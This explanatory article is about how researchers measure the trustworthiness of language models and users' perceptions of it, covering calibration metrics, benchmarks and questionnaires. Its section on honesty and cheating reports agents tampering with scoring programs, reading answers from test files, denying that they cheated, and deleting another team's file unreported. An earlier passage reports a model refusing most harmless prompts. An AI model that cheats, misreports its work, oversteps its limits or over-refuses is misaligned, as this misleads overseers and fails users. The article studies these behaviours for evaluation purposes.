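# Measuring how well users' trust in large language models matches the models' trustworthiness

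## What perceived and actual trustworthiness mean

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces answers in ordinary language. People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on LLMs, to look up facts, draft documents and make decisions, usually without checking every answer. How well this works depends on the model and on whether its users judge it correctly. Researchers call the model's real quality for these uses its actual trustworthiness, and a user's judgement of that quality its perceived trustworthiness.

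Suppose that a traveller, Ruth, is about to fly from Los Angeles to Phoenix in July. She asks a chatbot whether her ticket includes a cabin bag. It wrongly says yes, in a smooth paragraph that sets out the airline's rules in detail. Ruth believes it and pays a fee at the gate. She also asks whether she should change her watch when she lands. The chatbot replies briefly that she probably shouldn't, because Arizona does not move its clocks in summer. This is correct, since the two cities keep the same time in July. But Ruth remembers from a winter trip that Phoenix is an hour ahead, so she sets her watch forward and arrives an hour early for a meeting.

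### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, both of Ruth's mistakes are about "trust", but four separate terms are more useful. Actual trustworthiness is how far a model, in a stated use, does what its users need and are entitled to expect. Perceived trustworthiness is a user's judgement of that. Trust is an attitude, a user's willingness to depend on the model when something is at stake. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the model's output or handing it a task. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinctions in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, though they call reliance "trusting behavior".

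Each of the four can change while the other three stay the same. If the company behind the chatbot connects it to the airline's current rules, its actual trustworthiness on baggage questions rises, but Ruth, who hasn't noticed, thinks and acts as before. If a friend then complains to her about a bad hotel tip from the same chatbot, her opinion of it may slip from "nearly always right" to "usually right", which may still be good enough for her to keep trusting it. Schlicker and colleagues describe trust as a threshold that the evidence in a system's favour has to reach, and some people set the threshold lower than others.

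Ruth's trust can also drop while her opinion of the chatbot stays the same. After losing money to an online fraud, she might want more certainty before depending on any software, but keep using the chatbot at the airport because she has no time to look elsewhere. When the stakes change, her reliance can change even if her opinion of the chatbot and her general willingness to depend on it do not. For example, she might check an answer about a visa with the consulate. Behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence of what someone thinks of a chatbot.

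Users' behaviour still matters, because it leads to the harm or benefit, and trust influences it. Lee and See (2004) concluded in *Trust in automation*, a much-cited review, that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or its situations too unpredictable, for people to understand it completely, as is the case for nearly every LLM user.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that trust also requires perceived risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. They applied this requirement to ERASER, a collection of seven language datasets for research on explaining models' decisions, by looking for tasks that would take a person real effort (judged roughly by text length) and in which a wrong answer could do some harm. Only two or three of the seven datasets qualified.

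### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The most common list of qualities that make someone worth trusting comes from research on organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) names three. Ability means the skills and characteristics that give a party influence within some domain. Benevolence is how much the trusted party is believed to want to do good to the person trusting it, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is that person's perception that the trusted party keeps to principles the person finds acceptable.

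Ability applies to an LLM fairly easily. It means giving correct and useful answers, and the words "within some domain" matter because a model that writes excellent cover letters may be poor on baggage rules. Benevolence is harder to apply, since it is unclear whether a model wants anything. For automated systems, Lee and See used purpose instead, which Liao and Sundar (2022) explain as the reason people developed the automation. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, their paper, lists "intention benevolence" among the qualities of an AI model. In practice, one can ask whose interests the product serves. A chatbot that steered Ruth towards an airline because the airline paid its maker would fail this test even if every fact in its answer were correct. Integrity could cover whether the model keeps what a user has typed private, signals when an answer is uncertain, and cites only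 sources that exist.

Mayer and colleagues define ability as something the trusted party has, but benevolence as something the person trusting them believes and integrity as something that person perceives. A questionnaire based on these definitions therefore measures perceived trustworthiness, and checking whether the answers are accurate requires separate evidence of the model's ability, benevolence and integrity. A set of test questions can provide that evidence for ability, but it is much less clear what could provide it for benevolence.

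### Warranted trust

A user can also be right about a model's trustworthiness for the wrong reason. Jacovi and colleagues treat all trust in AI as trust that a model will keep some contract, meaning an expectation such as "the answers are correct" or "the model does not discriminate by race". A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. To account for users who are right for the wrong reason, they call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted if something else does.

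Their example is a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good models and good interfaces, so the two are correlated, although neither causes the other. If a user trusts a model because of its interface, making the model worse would not reduce that trust, so the trust is unwarranted. The user may still never be disappointed if the model happens to be good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) similarly says that warranted trust should mostly be appropriate, but appropriate trust need not be warranted.

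This definition can be tested by experiment. A researcher measures how much users trust a model, then changes the model's ability, by handicapping it or replacing it with a source that is always right, and measures trust again. How much trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted. Ruth's belief in the baggage answer would probably fail this test, because it rested on the smooth, detailed prose, which a worse model could also write. Her doubt about the time in Phoenix was also unwarranted, because it came from an old memory rather than a weakness in the model. If trust doesn't change in such an experiment, the result is hard to interpret, because users who saw only a handful of answers may have had no chance to notice that the model had changed.

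Jacovi and colleagues also think that trust in a model's correctness concerns more than its overall accuracy. To put numbers on their example of a model that scores loan applicants, suppose it is right for 90 of every 100 applicants in one group and 10 of every 100 in another group of the same size. Its overall accuracy is 50 percent, no better than a coin toss. But a loan officer who learns of this pattern can use the scores for the first group and ignore them for the second. The officer now has good grounds for trusting the model in some cases, because they can tell where it is likely to be right.

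### How users infer trustworthiness from cues

Nobody can observe a model's trustworthiness directly. The Trustworthiness Assessment Model of Schlicker and colleagues describes how people judge it anyway. It adapts Brunswik's lens model and Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model, two psychological theories of how people judge things they cannot see, such as each other's personalities. Just as someone might infer from a person's talkativeness and colourful clothes that the person is extraverted, a user infers a system's trustworthiness from its visible features.

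Users start with their own standards, which Schlicker and colleagues compare to a list of requirements. Ruth's list might have correct travel facts at the top and privacy far below. The system's actual trustworthiness is the degree to which its characteristics meet her list for a particular task at a particular time. Ruth does not know all of these characteristics, so she relies on cues, which can be almost anything, including the look of the interface, the time an answer takes, a published accuracy figure or a company logo. Based on these cues, she ticks some boxes, crosses out others and leaves some empty because she does not know. The completed list is the system's perceived trustworthiness.

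How closely Ruth's list matches the true one depends on four conditions, two on the system's side and two on hers. *Relevance* is how strongly a cue correlates with actual trustworthiness. The chatbot's error rate on baggage questions would be highly relevant, while a humanlike manner may be irrelevant, since a designer can give one to any system. *Availability* is whether the user can access the cue. Ruth has no access to the error rate. *Detection* is whether the user notices the cue. A warning in pale grey type below the answer is available but easy to miss.

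*Utilisation*, the last condition, is whether she interprets the cue correctly and gives it the right weight. Ruth took the hedge in the answer about her watch for ignorance, and she gave her winter trip more weight than the explanation in front of her. Schlicker and colleagues cite research suggesting that such misjudgements are common. Lay people seem to rely more on a few experiences of their own than on large-scale test results, and a system's early errors affect them more than later ones. A failure in any one of the four conditions can make the judgement inaccurate. An earlier paper, *Towards Warranted Trust*, named the same four.

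A wrong judgement is therefore not always the user's fault. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish an accurate assessment, which matches the system, from a justified one, which uses the available cues properly. If nothing on the screen could have shown Ruth that the baggage rules were out of date, her belief might have been justified but inaccurate, and training her to read more carefully would not have corrected it. Cues from other people can also cause errors, because a friend's recommendation or a "trustworthy AI" label reflects the standards of whoever gave it, which may differ from Ruth's.

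*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which compares how students and employees see their university's chatbot and ChatGPT, applies Schlicker and colleagues' model to LLMs and extends it to narrower perceptions, such as how often users think a chatbot invents things or how private they think it is. This extension makes the model easier to test because each perception corresponds to a definite property of the system. The model as a whole is still a theory. Schlicker and colleagues present no data of their own and concede that people may be unable to say what their standards are or which cues they used.

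Their definition of actual trustworthiness also makes it hard to measure. Because it depends on each user's standards, the same system can have a different actual trustworthiness for each user, and a user can raise it by expecting less. That is reasonable when one person is choosing a tool. A novice may be well served by a diagnostic system that is right 85 percent of the time, while an expert who does better than that unaided may want 95. But a researcher who let the standard vary with every participant would have nothing fixed to compare participants' judgements with. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand what users are "entitled to expect" for a stated use.

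### Fixing the object before measuring

It is equally important to specify what Ruth is judging. It might be one answer, a type of question, the current version of the model, or the whole product, including its search tool, interface and brand. Liao and Sundar distinguish trust in a model from trust in the company behind it and trust in AI as a technology, and add that users cannot always tell these apart.

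A user's judgement can be accurate at one level but look wrong when compared with trustworthiness at another. Suppose a chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 travel questions correctly, including only 60 of the 100 about baggage. A user who thinks it is right about 90 percent of the time is correct about travel questions overall but 30 percentage points too high about baggage. A single factual answer has no accuracy rate because it is either right or wrong, and the user has to decide which. The model's version also matters because a company can replace the model underneath a product without changing the product's name, leaving users with opinions about a model that is no longer there.

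The description should also include the users and the stakes. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a system that classifies skin cancers with 95 percent accuracy on light skin and 80 percent on dark skin. If a light-skinned user and a dark-skinned user both require 90 percent accuracy, the system meets that standard only for the first. The stakes matter because an error rate that is tolerable in restaurant tips would be alarming in drug doses. For similar reasons, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, suspect that very general conclusions about trustworthiness will be hard to reach, and think that research on particular, fairly narrow uses will often be more productive.

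### The open question and the missing comparison

Anwar and colleagues set out more than 200 research questions, including how accurately users perceive the reliability of LLM outputs and whether they improve with practice. They ask both how reliable a typical user thinks a model is and how well users can predict which problems it will fail on. These are different skills, because someone can know that a model is right nine times in ten without knowing which answers are wrong. One of their examples is a US lawyer whose legal brief cited a court case that ChatGPT had made up.

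Surveying users is not enough to measure whether their trust matches a model's trustworthiness. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two conferences on AI ethics and found that the field tends to confuse measuring trust, a state of mind, with measuring trustworthiness, a property of systems. They found no explicit attempt to verify or validate the measurement in 34 of the papers. That proportion may not hold more widely, because the sample excludes work published elsewhere, including most psychological research on automation.

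Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that researchers need valid and reliable measures of both actual and perceived trustworthiness, and a valid way to compare the two, before anyone can align them. They see no single correct way to do this, because there is no ground truth for how much trustworthiness a given accuracy or explainability score represents. The two measures also have to cover the same characteristics. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of baggage questions correctly and its users rate their trust in it at 4 out of 5. There is no basis for equating a 4 with 80 percent, and some users may have been rating how polite the chatbot was. If the researcher instead asks users how many of 100 baggage answers they expect to be correct, their replies and the model's score at least both describe accuracy in the same unit.

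## Measuring how trustworthy a model is

Judging whether Ruth trusts her chatbot too much requires measuring how trustworthy the chatbot is. The usual first measure is accuracy, the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. Accuracy is enough if Ruth only wants to know how many of 100 answers about baggage are right. But she also needs the chatbot to give the same answer when she rephrases a question, and to express some doubt when it is likely to be wrong. If it can change her booking, she needs it to do so only when she asks.

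Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that average accuracy shows a system's capability, not its dependability. They say a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. One of their cases is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a legal dispute over an airline chatbot that gave wrong information about bereavement fares. A researcher testing such a chatbot might define failure as any false statement about a fare, and use questions that real passengers have typed, including misspellings. Pan and colleagues would count it as a success if the chatbot recognised that it lacked the information and passed the passenger to staff. They add that evidence may no longer hold after a company changes the model's instructions or tools, as well as after it replaces the model.

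### A profile or a single score

In *TrustLLM*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure many qualities at once. After reviewing 600 papers, they named eight qualities of a trustworthy LLM: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness (steady performance when inputs change), privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. They found transparency and accountability too hard to test, and measured the other six in 16 models with more than 30 datasets. Their main result was a chart that ranks the models on each task.

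The models are now long out of date, but one result still shows why a profile is useful. Llama2-7b, a small model from Meta, refused to answer 57 percent of harmless prompts. This caution would look like a strength in a test that counted only harmful answers, but a user with an innocent question would find the model useless more than half the time. Sun and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to be more trustworthy, though even GPT-4, the best at recognising stereotypes, identified them correctly only 65 percent of the time.

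A fixed set of questions quickly becomes outdated, partly because models may have memorised the answers during training. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces TrustGen, the successor to TrustLLM, which uses software to keep producing new questions. One part of the software collects raw material from datasets, the web or another model, such as the statement that spitting in public is uncivilised. Another turns it into a question with a known answer ("Is spitting in public considered good behavior?"). A third rewords the question or changes its format, so that the result depends less on one phrasing. People then check the questions.

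TrustGen covers the six qualities that TrustLLM tested and adds "advanced AI risk", meaning dangers expected from more capable systems. Huang and colleagues convert every result to a 0 to 100 scale, where higher is better, then average the results within each quality and average the seven qualities. The 19 LLMs scored between 74.93 and 82.75. Some models that anyone can download did about as well as the best closed ones. Huang and colleagues caution that a high score does not make a model trustworthy in every context.

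The totals are so close that the ranking depends heavily on the weight given to each quality. The table below shows the averages of two models, recalculated from the published scores.

| Qualities in the average | Mixtral-8x22B | Claude-3.5-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 81.08 | 78.56 |
| All except advanced AI risk | 80.58 | 82.37 |
| All except advanced AI risk and privacy | 81.15 | 82.61 |

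Mixtral leads only because of advanced AI risk, on which it scored 84.10 and Claude scored 55.70. This quality makes up a seventh of the plain average, or about 14 percent. If its weight falls below about 6 percent and the other six qualities share the rest equally, Claude moves ahead. The last row leaves out privacy because 16 of the 19 models have identical published scores for privacy and fairness, which looks like a copying error. The ranking reverses whether or not privacy is included.

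*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) shows the same effect with DecodingTrust, another collection of tests. When three measures of robustness carry 60 percent of the weight, GPT-4 scores higher than Llama-2, 71.9 to 69.7. When avoiding toxic language carries 30 percent and each of seven other measures carries 10 percent, Llama-2 scores higher, 75.8 to 63.6.

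Steinle's remedy is to draw many sets of weights at random and report how often each model comes first. Among 21 models tested with TrustLLM, GPT-4 came first under 44.9 percent of the weightings, and only five models ever came first. Steinle acknowledges that this method gives a model no credit for often being a close second. Baidu's ERNIE, for example, had the second-highest score in a simple average of the results but never came first.

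A plain average of metrics still involves a choice of weights. *Coverage of LLM Trustworthiness Metrics in the Current Tool Landscape* (Helmer, Stein and colleagues, 2025) lists 43 metrics for monitoring LLMs, of which 28 relate to robustness and only 4 to privacy. Anyone who averaged all 43 would give robustness far more weight than privacy without having decided to. Another problem is that 19 of the metrics came from the team's search for methods that use a second LLM as a judge, and such judges can be inconsistent and sensitive to the wording of their instructions.

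It is safer to publish the whole profile and to calculate a total only for a stated use, with weights chosen before the results are known. For some qualities, a minimum standard makes more sense than a weight. If Ruth's chatbot revealed her passport number to other passengers, better answers about baggage would not make up for it.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two chatbots are both right 90 percent of the time, but only one signals doubt about the answers it gets wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that this chatbot is much more useful, because its users know which answers to check. The signal is its model confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer being right.

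Researchers can measure a model's confidence by reading the probabilities it calculates for each piece of text it produces, asking it to state its confidence as a percentage, or interpreting behaviour such as hedging and refusing to answer. These methods can disagree. For example, a model's internal probabilities may be accurate while its stated percentages are not. Users usually see only the text, so a study of what they can learn from a model should measure the confidence that the text expresses.

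Three common measures of this signal's quality require only the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer is right. Suppose Ruth's chatbot answers ten questions. It states 90 percent confidence in five answers, four of which are right, and 60 percent confidence in the other five, two of which are right.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** measures calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and the share of answers that prove right. The researcher sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

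ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For the chatbot, this is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15. A perfect score is zero. The result can change with the number of bins, so studies that use different bins are hard to compare.

**The area under the curve (AUROC)** measures discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

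AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

The chatbot's six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 of them, and 10 are ties, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24 = 0.71. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it would stay the same if the chatbot lowered each of them by 30 points.

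**The Brier score** is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The chatbot's Brier score is (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) ÷ 10 = 0.225, and lower scores are better. A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting its true probability estimate. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

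ECE lacks this property and can be badly misleading on its own. The chatbot is right six times in ten. A forecaster that attaches "60 percent" to every answer would have a perfect ECE, because its confidence matches the chatbot's accuracy exactly, but it could not help Ruth decide which answers to check.

| Confidence stated | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: 90% or 60% | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
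| Base rate: always 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| Chatbot after correction: 80% or 40% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 |
| Perfect: 100% if right, 0% if wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The Brier score ranks the four in a sensible order because it reflects both calibration and discrimination. The chatbot's score of 0.225 equals the base-rate forecaster's 0.240, plus 0.025 for poor calibration, minus 0.040 for separating better answers from worse ones. Correcting the stated percentages removes the 0.025 penalty and leaves the AUROC unchanged.

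*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A model is right half the time, and a confidence estimator assigns 75 percent to every right answer and 25 percent to every wrong one. Anyone who accepts only answers above 50 percent will accept every right answer and reject every wrong one, yet the estimator's ECE is 0.25. An estimator that always gives 50 percent has an ECE of 0.

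They also object that ECE is the same whatever the stakes. Someone deciding on a large share purchase might require 90 percent confidence, and would then reject every answer in this example, including the right ones. Their alternative, EURO, takes the required confidence, *t*, into account. Each right answer that the user accepts earns 1 − *t* points, and each wrong answer that the user rejects earns *t*. EURO divides the total by what a perfect estimator would earn. With *t* at 0.5, the 75/25 estimator scores 1.0 and the constant one scores 0.5. With *t* at 0.9, both score 0.9, because both lead the user to reject everything. The drawback is that someone has to choose *t* or average over many values of it.

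### How well calibrated current models are

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 LLMs on six sets of questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88 percent and their accuracy was 79 percent. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and when judging whether a given answer was false. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well.

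These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed a test called LifeEval in which only difficulty varies. They tell the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached, and ask it to guess the age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the true probability. On the hardest version, within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2 percent and the true probability was 9.6 percent. On the easiest, within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5 percent and the true probability was 92.0 percent.

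Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence changing less than accuracy as questions get harder. A model's average overconfidence therefore depends partly on how hard the test is, and the same model could appear underconfident on a test of only easy questions. Researchers need to measure calibration on questions about as hard as those users ask, and preferably report results for easy and hard questions separately.

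Models that reason step by step before answering were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others. Their stated confidence also correlated more strongly with the true probability (0.94 against 0.48). The test included models such as GPT-4o and o3, which newer ones have replaced, so the exact gaps are probably different for the models people use now.

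Part of the problem seems to arise when developers train a raw text predictor to be an assistant that follows instructions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six downloadable models before and after this training, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Average accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points, but ECE also rose by 0.131, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the worse calibration.

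They also showed each model the same answer twice, once as its own reply and once as a suggestion from the user, and asked how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, depending on how they asked. Presenting answers as the user's made the models better calibrated without retraining. Measured calibration therefore depends on both the model and how it is asked, and a study should report both.

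Few developers publish such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They describe the check as an illustration, not a full survey, and note that OpenAI did report calibration for GPT-4.

### Twelve metrics for agents

An agent is an LLM that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking. Its mistakes can do harm before anyone reads its answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics under four headings, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

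| Heading | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs of a task that succeed, averaged over tasks |
| | Types of action | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps that one would have to edit to turn one run into another |
| | Resources | e^(−*v*), where *v* is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
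| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats or tool names |
| | Prompt | The same ratio after rewording the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − ECE |
| | Discrimination | AUROC |
| | Brier | 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
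| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, over tasks with a violation |

The outcome formula measures how consistently an agent gets the same result on a task, whether that result is success or failure, so the score means little without accuracy beside it. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of the same task, *p* is 0.8 and its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that succeeds in all ten runs scores 1, but so does one that fails in all ten, since (2 × 0 − 1)² is also 1. An agent that succeeds half the time gets the lowest score, 0, because its next result is the hardest to predict.

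The robustness ratios have a similar limit, because a less accurate agent can score higher. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 60 percent when someone rewords the task scores 0.75, while one that is 20 percent accurate with either wording scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separate reliability from ability, so that a rise in accuracy is not mistaken for a rise in reliability.

Their printed formula for discrimination gives no credit for ties, which would reduce the AUROC of Ruth's chatbot from 0.71 to 0.50. This matters in practice because models often output round numbers, which produce many ties. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91.4 percent of the confidences stated by non-reasoning models were multiples of five.

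Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on tasks from GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling problems, and τ-bench, in which the agent acts as a customer service worker who can issue refunds and change bookings. They ran each task five times, then repeated it with reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberate tool failures.

Over these two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had already completed, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone merely rephrased the request. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, so their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But discrimination, which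 is how well confidence separates successes from failures, did not improve on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the worst harms are rare, and an average would hide them. They calculate safety by multiplying the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations, which are rated 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that commits one violation of the highest severity in 100 tasks, such as exposing customers' data, therefore scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If safety were one of four equal parts of the overall score, this violation would lower the total by only 0.0025. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat any decline in safety as a reason to stop, whatever the other scores are. An agent that commits four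 minor violations in 100 tasks also scores 0.99, since 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, so one should also look at compliance and harm separately.

The two sets of tasks are a small sample of what agents do, and another LLM judged the violations. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. Errors in the tests can also distort the results. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. Leaving out the faulty tasks made the agents look better calibrated, because a wrong answer key makes a rightly confident agent appear overconfident.

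### Honesty, sycophancy and cheating

None of these metrics directly measures whether a model treats its user fairly. Tests of the model's behavior can provide some evidence of what Mayer and colleagues call integrity.

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers can measure it by asking a model the same question several times and changing only the opinion the user expresses. For example, a chatbot is sycophantic if it tells Ruth that Phoenix and Los Angeles are on the same time in July, but changes its answer when she says she remembers a difference. Sun and colleagues tested whether models adapted their answers to the user's persona and stated preferences. The less sycophantic models were also better at pointing out factual errors in what users wrote.

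Honesty about actions is easier to check, because a researcher can compare an agent's account of its work with a log of what it did. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. The denial may be worse for users than the cheating, because they cannot rely on asking a model whether it cheated.

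In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the widest public comparison of cheating. It gives each of 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent.

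Differences this large are unlikely to be chance, but a single rate doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. A model with a rate of 4 percent might cheat occasionally in many scenarios, or every time in one of the 25 and never in the others. A user whose work resembles that one scenario would encounter cheating much more often than the average suggests. The rate also counts a deleted file the same as a harmless shortcut. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge what it counts as cheating.

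The title of a report by Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, gives one reason to test models on minor tasks. The claim is plausible, but a cheating rate measured on ordinary tasks cannot confirm it, and agents may behave differently in real work than in a test.

How often a model cheats also depends on its instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked each of the 1,518 runs. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean failure, but four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions. A rate measured with one set of instructions may therefore poorly predict the rate in a product that uses another.

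The same experiment shows how cheating can distort measures of ability. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but they solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some found published solutions online, and others read the answers from the test's files. Earlier audits of similar tests found far less cheating, and one found it in only 0.3 percent of the logs it examined. Unless someone has checked the runs closely, an agent's accuracy may partly measure its ability to find existing answers.

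## Measuring how trustworthy users think a model is

To find out how trustworthy Ruth thinks her chatbot is, researchers have to ask her. Test results can show only how often the chatbot is right. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that conversation records show what users say next but leave their private beliefs largely unobserved. Researchers have three main ways to ask.

| Instrument | Example | What it measures | When to use it |
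|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Rate "I am confident in the AI" from 1 to 7 | A general attitude, or an impression of qualities such as fairness | To compare groups of users, or follow the same users over time |
| Stated probability | "How many of 100 baggage answers will be right?" | Human confidence, in the same unit as accuracy | To find out whether users expect too much or too little |
| Incentivised probability | The same question, with pay that depends on how close the reply is to the truth | The same, with a reason to answer honestly | When people may exaggerate or answer carelessly |

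Trust ratings and accuracy are in different units, so only a user's probability estimates can show whether they think too highly of a chatbot. Even these estimates work only for things that someone can check, which excludes whether the chatbot's maker has the user's interests at heart.

### How researchers build a questionnaire

Attitudes are hard to capture in one question, so a questionnaire, or scale, usually combines several statements, called items. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues explain each step of building one in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*. Their scale, PT-LLM-8, has one item for each of the eight qualities of a trustworthy model in TrustLLM, the set of tests by Sun and colleagues. Each item completes the sentence "I trust my primary LLM will…", for example with "provide information that is factually accurate and reliable". Users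 rate each item from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely).

Experts reviewed drafts of the items, and a pilot study checked that people understood them. The team then recruited 966 people in the UK and removed 214 who gave incomplete answers, rarely used LLMs or failed attention checks, leaving 752.

The next step is factor analysis, which identifies groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. If people who rate their LLM highly for accuracy also tend to rate it highly for fairness and privacy, a single underlying attitude, or factor, may explain all three ratings. If privacy ratings vary independently of the others, the scale probably measures at least two things. Researchers usually look for patterns in one part of the sample and test them on another, because a pattern in one set of answers may be a coincidence. In one half of their sample, Yankouskaya and colleagues found that one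 factor accounted for 64 percent of the variation in ratings and the next for 8 percent. A one-factor model fitted the other half acceptably, so they recommend adding the eight ratings into a total score.

They also measured internal consistency, which is how closely the items agree with one another. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. When all items vary equally, it depends only on the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

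alpha = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

PT-LLM-8 has eight items with an average correlation of 0.55, so alpha is 4.4 ÷ 4.85 = 0.91. Researchers generally regard an alpha above 0.8 as good. But alpha rises with the number of items. With the same average correlation, four items would give 0.83 and sixteen would give 0.95. A high alpha also doesn't show that the items measure the right thing, since eight statements about a chatbot's politeness could correlate just as closely.

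For that reason, researchers also compare scores with related measures. Yankouskaya and colleagues expected agreeable people to give higher ratings, because such people tend to trust others more, and agreeable people did give higher ratings. So did users who said that their LLM helped them a lot in their personal lives. These results suggest that the scale measures something like trust, but they do not show that users' judgements are accurate, because none of the comparisons included a measure of how well the LLMs worked.

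The wording of the items is also a weakness. Yankouskaya and colleagues set out to measure perceived trustworthiness, which they distinguish from trust, yet every item begins with "I trust". A user who thinks an LLM is accurate but is reluctant to depend on any software might not know how to answer.

### Trust and distrust in the Jian scale

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published what is now the most widely used scale in research on trust in AI. They designed it to measure trust in automation, long before LLMs existed. It has seven items that express trust and five that express distrust, all rated from 1 to 7. In their data, trust and distrust had an almost perfect negative correlation (−0.95 to −0.96). Many researchers therefore reverse the five distrust ratings, so that 7 becomes 1, and average all twelve.

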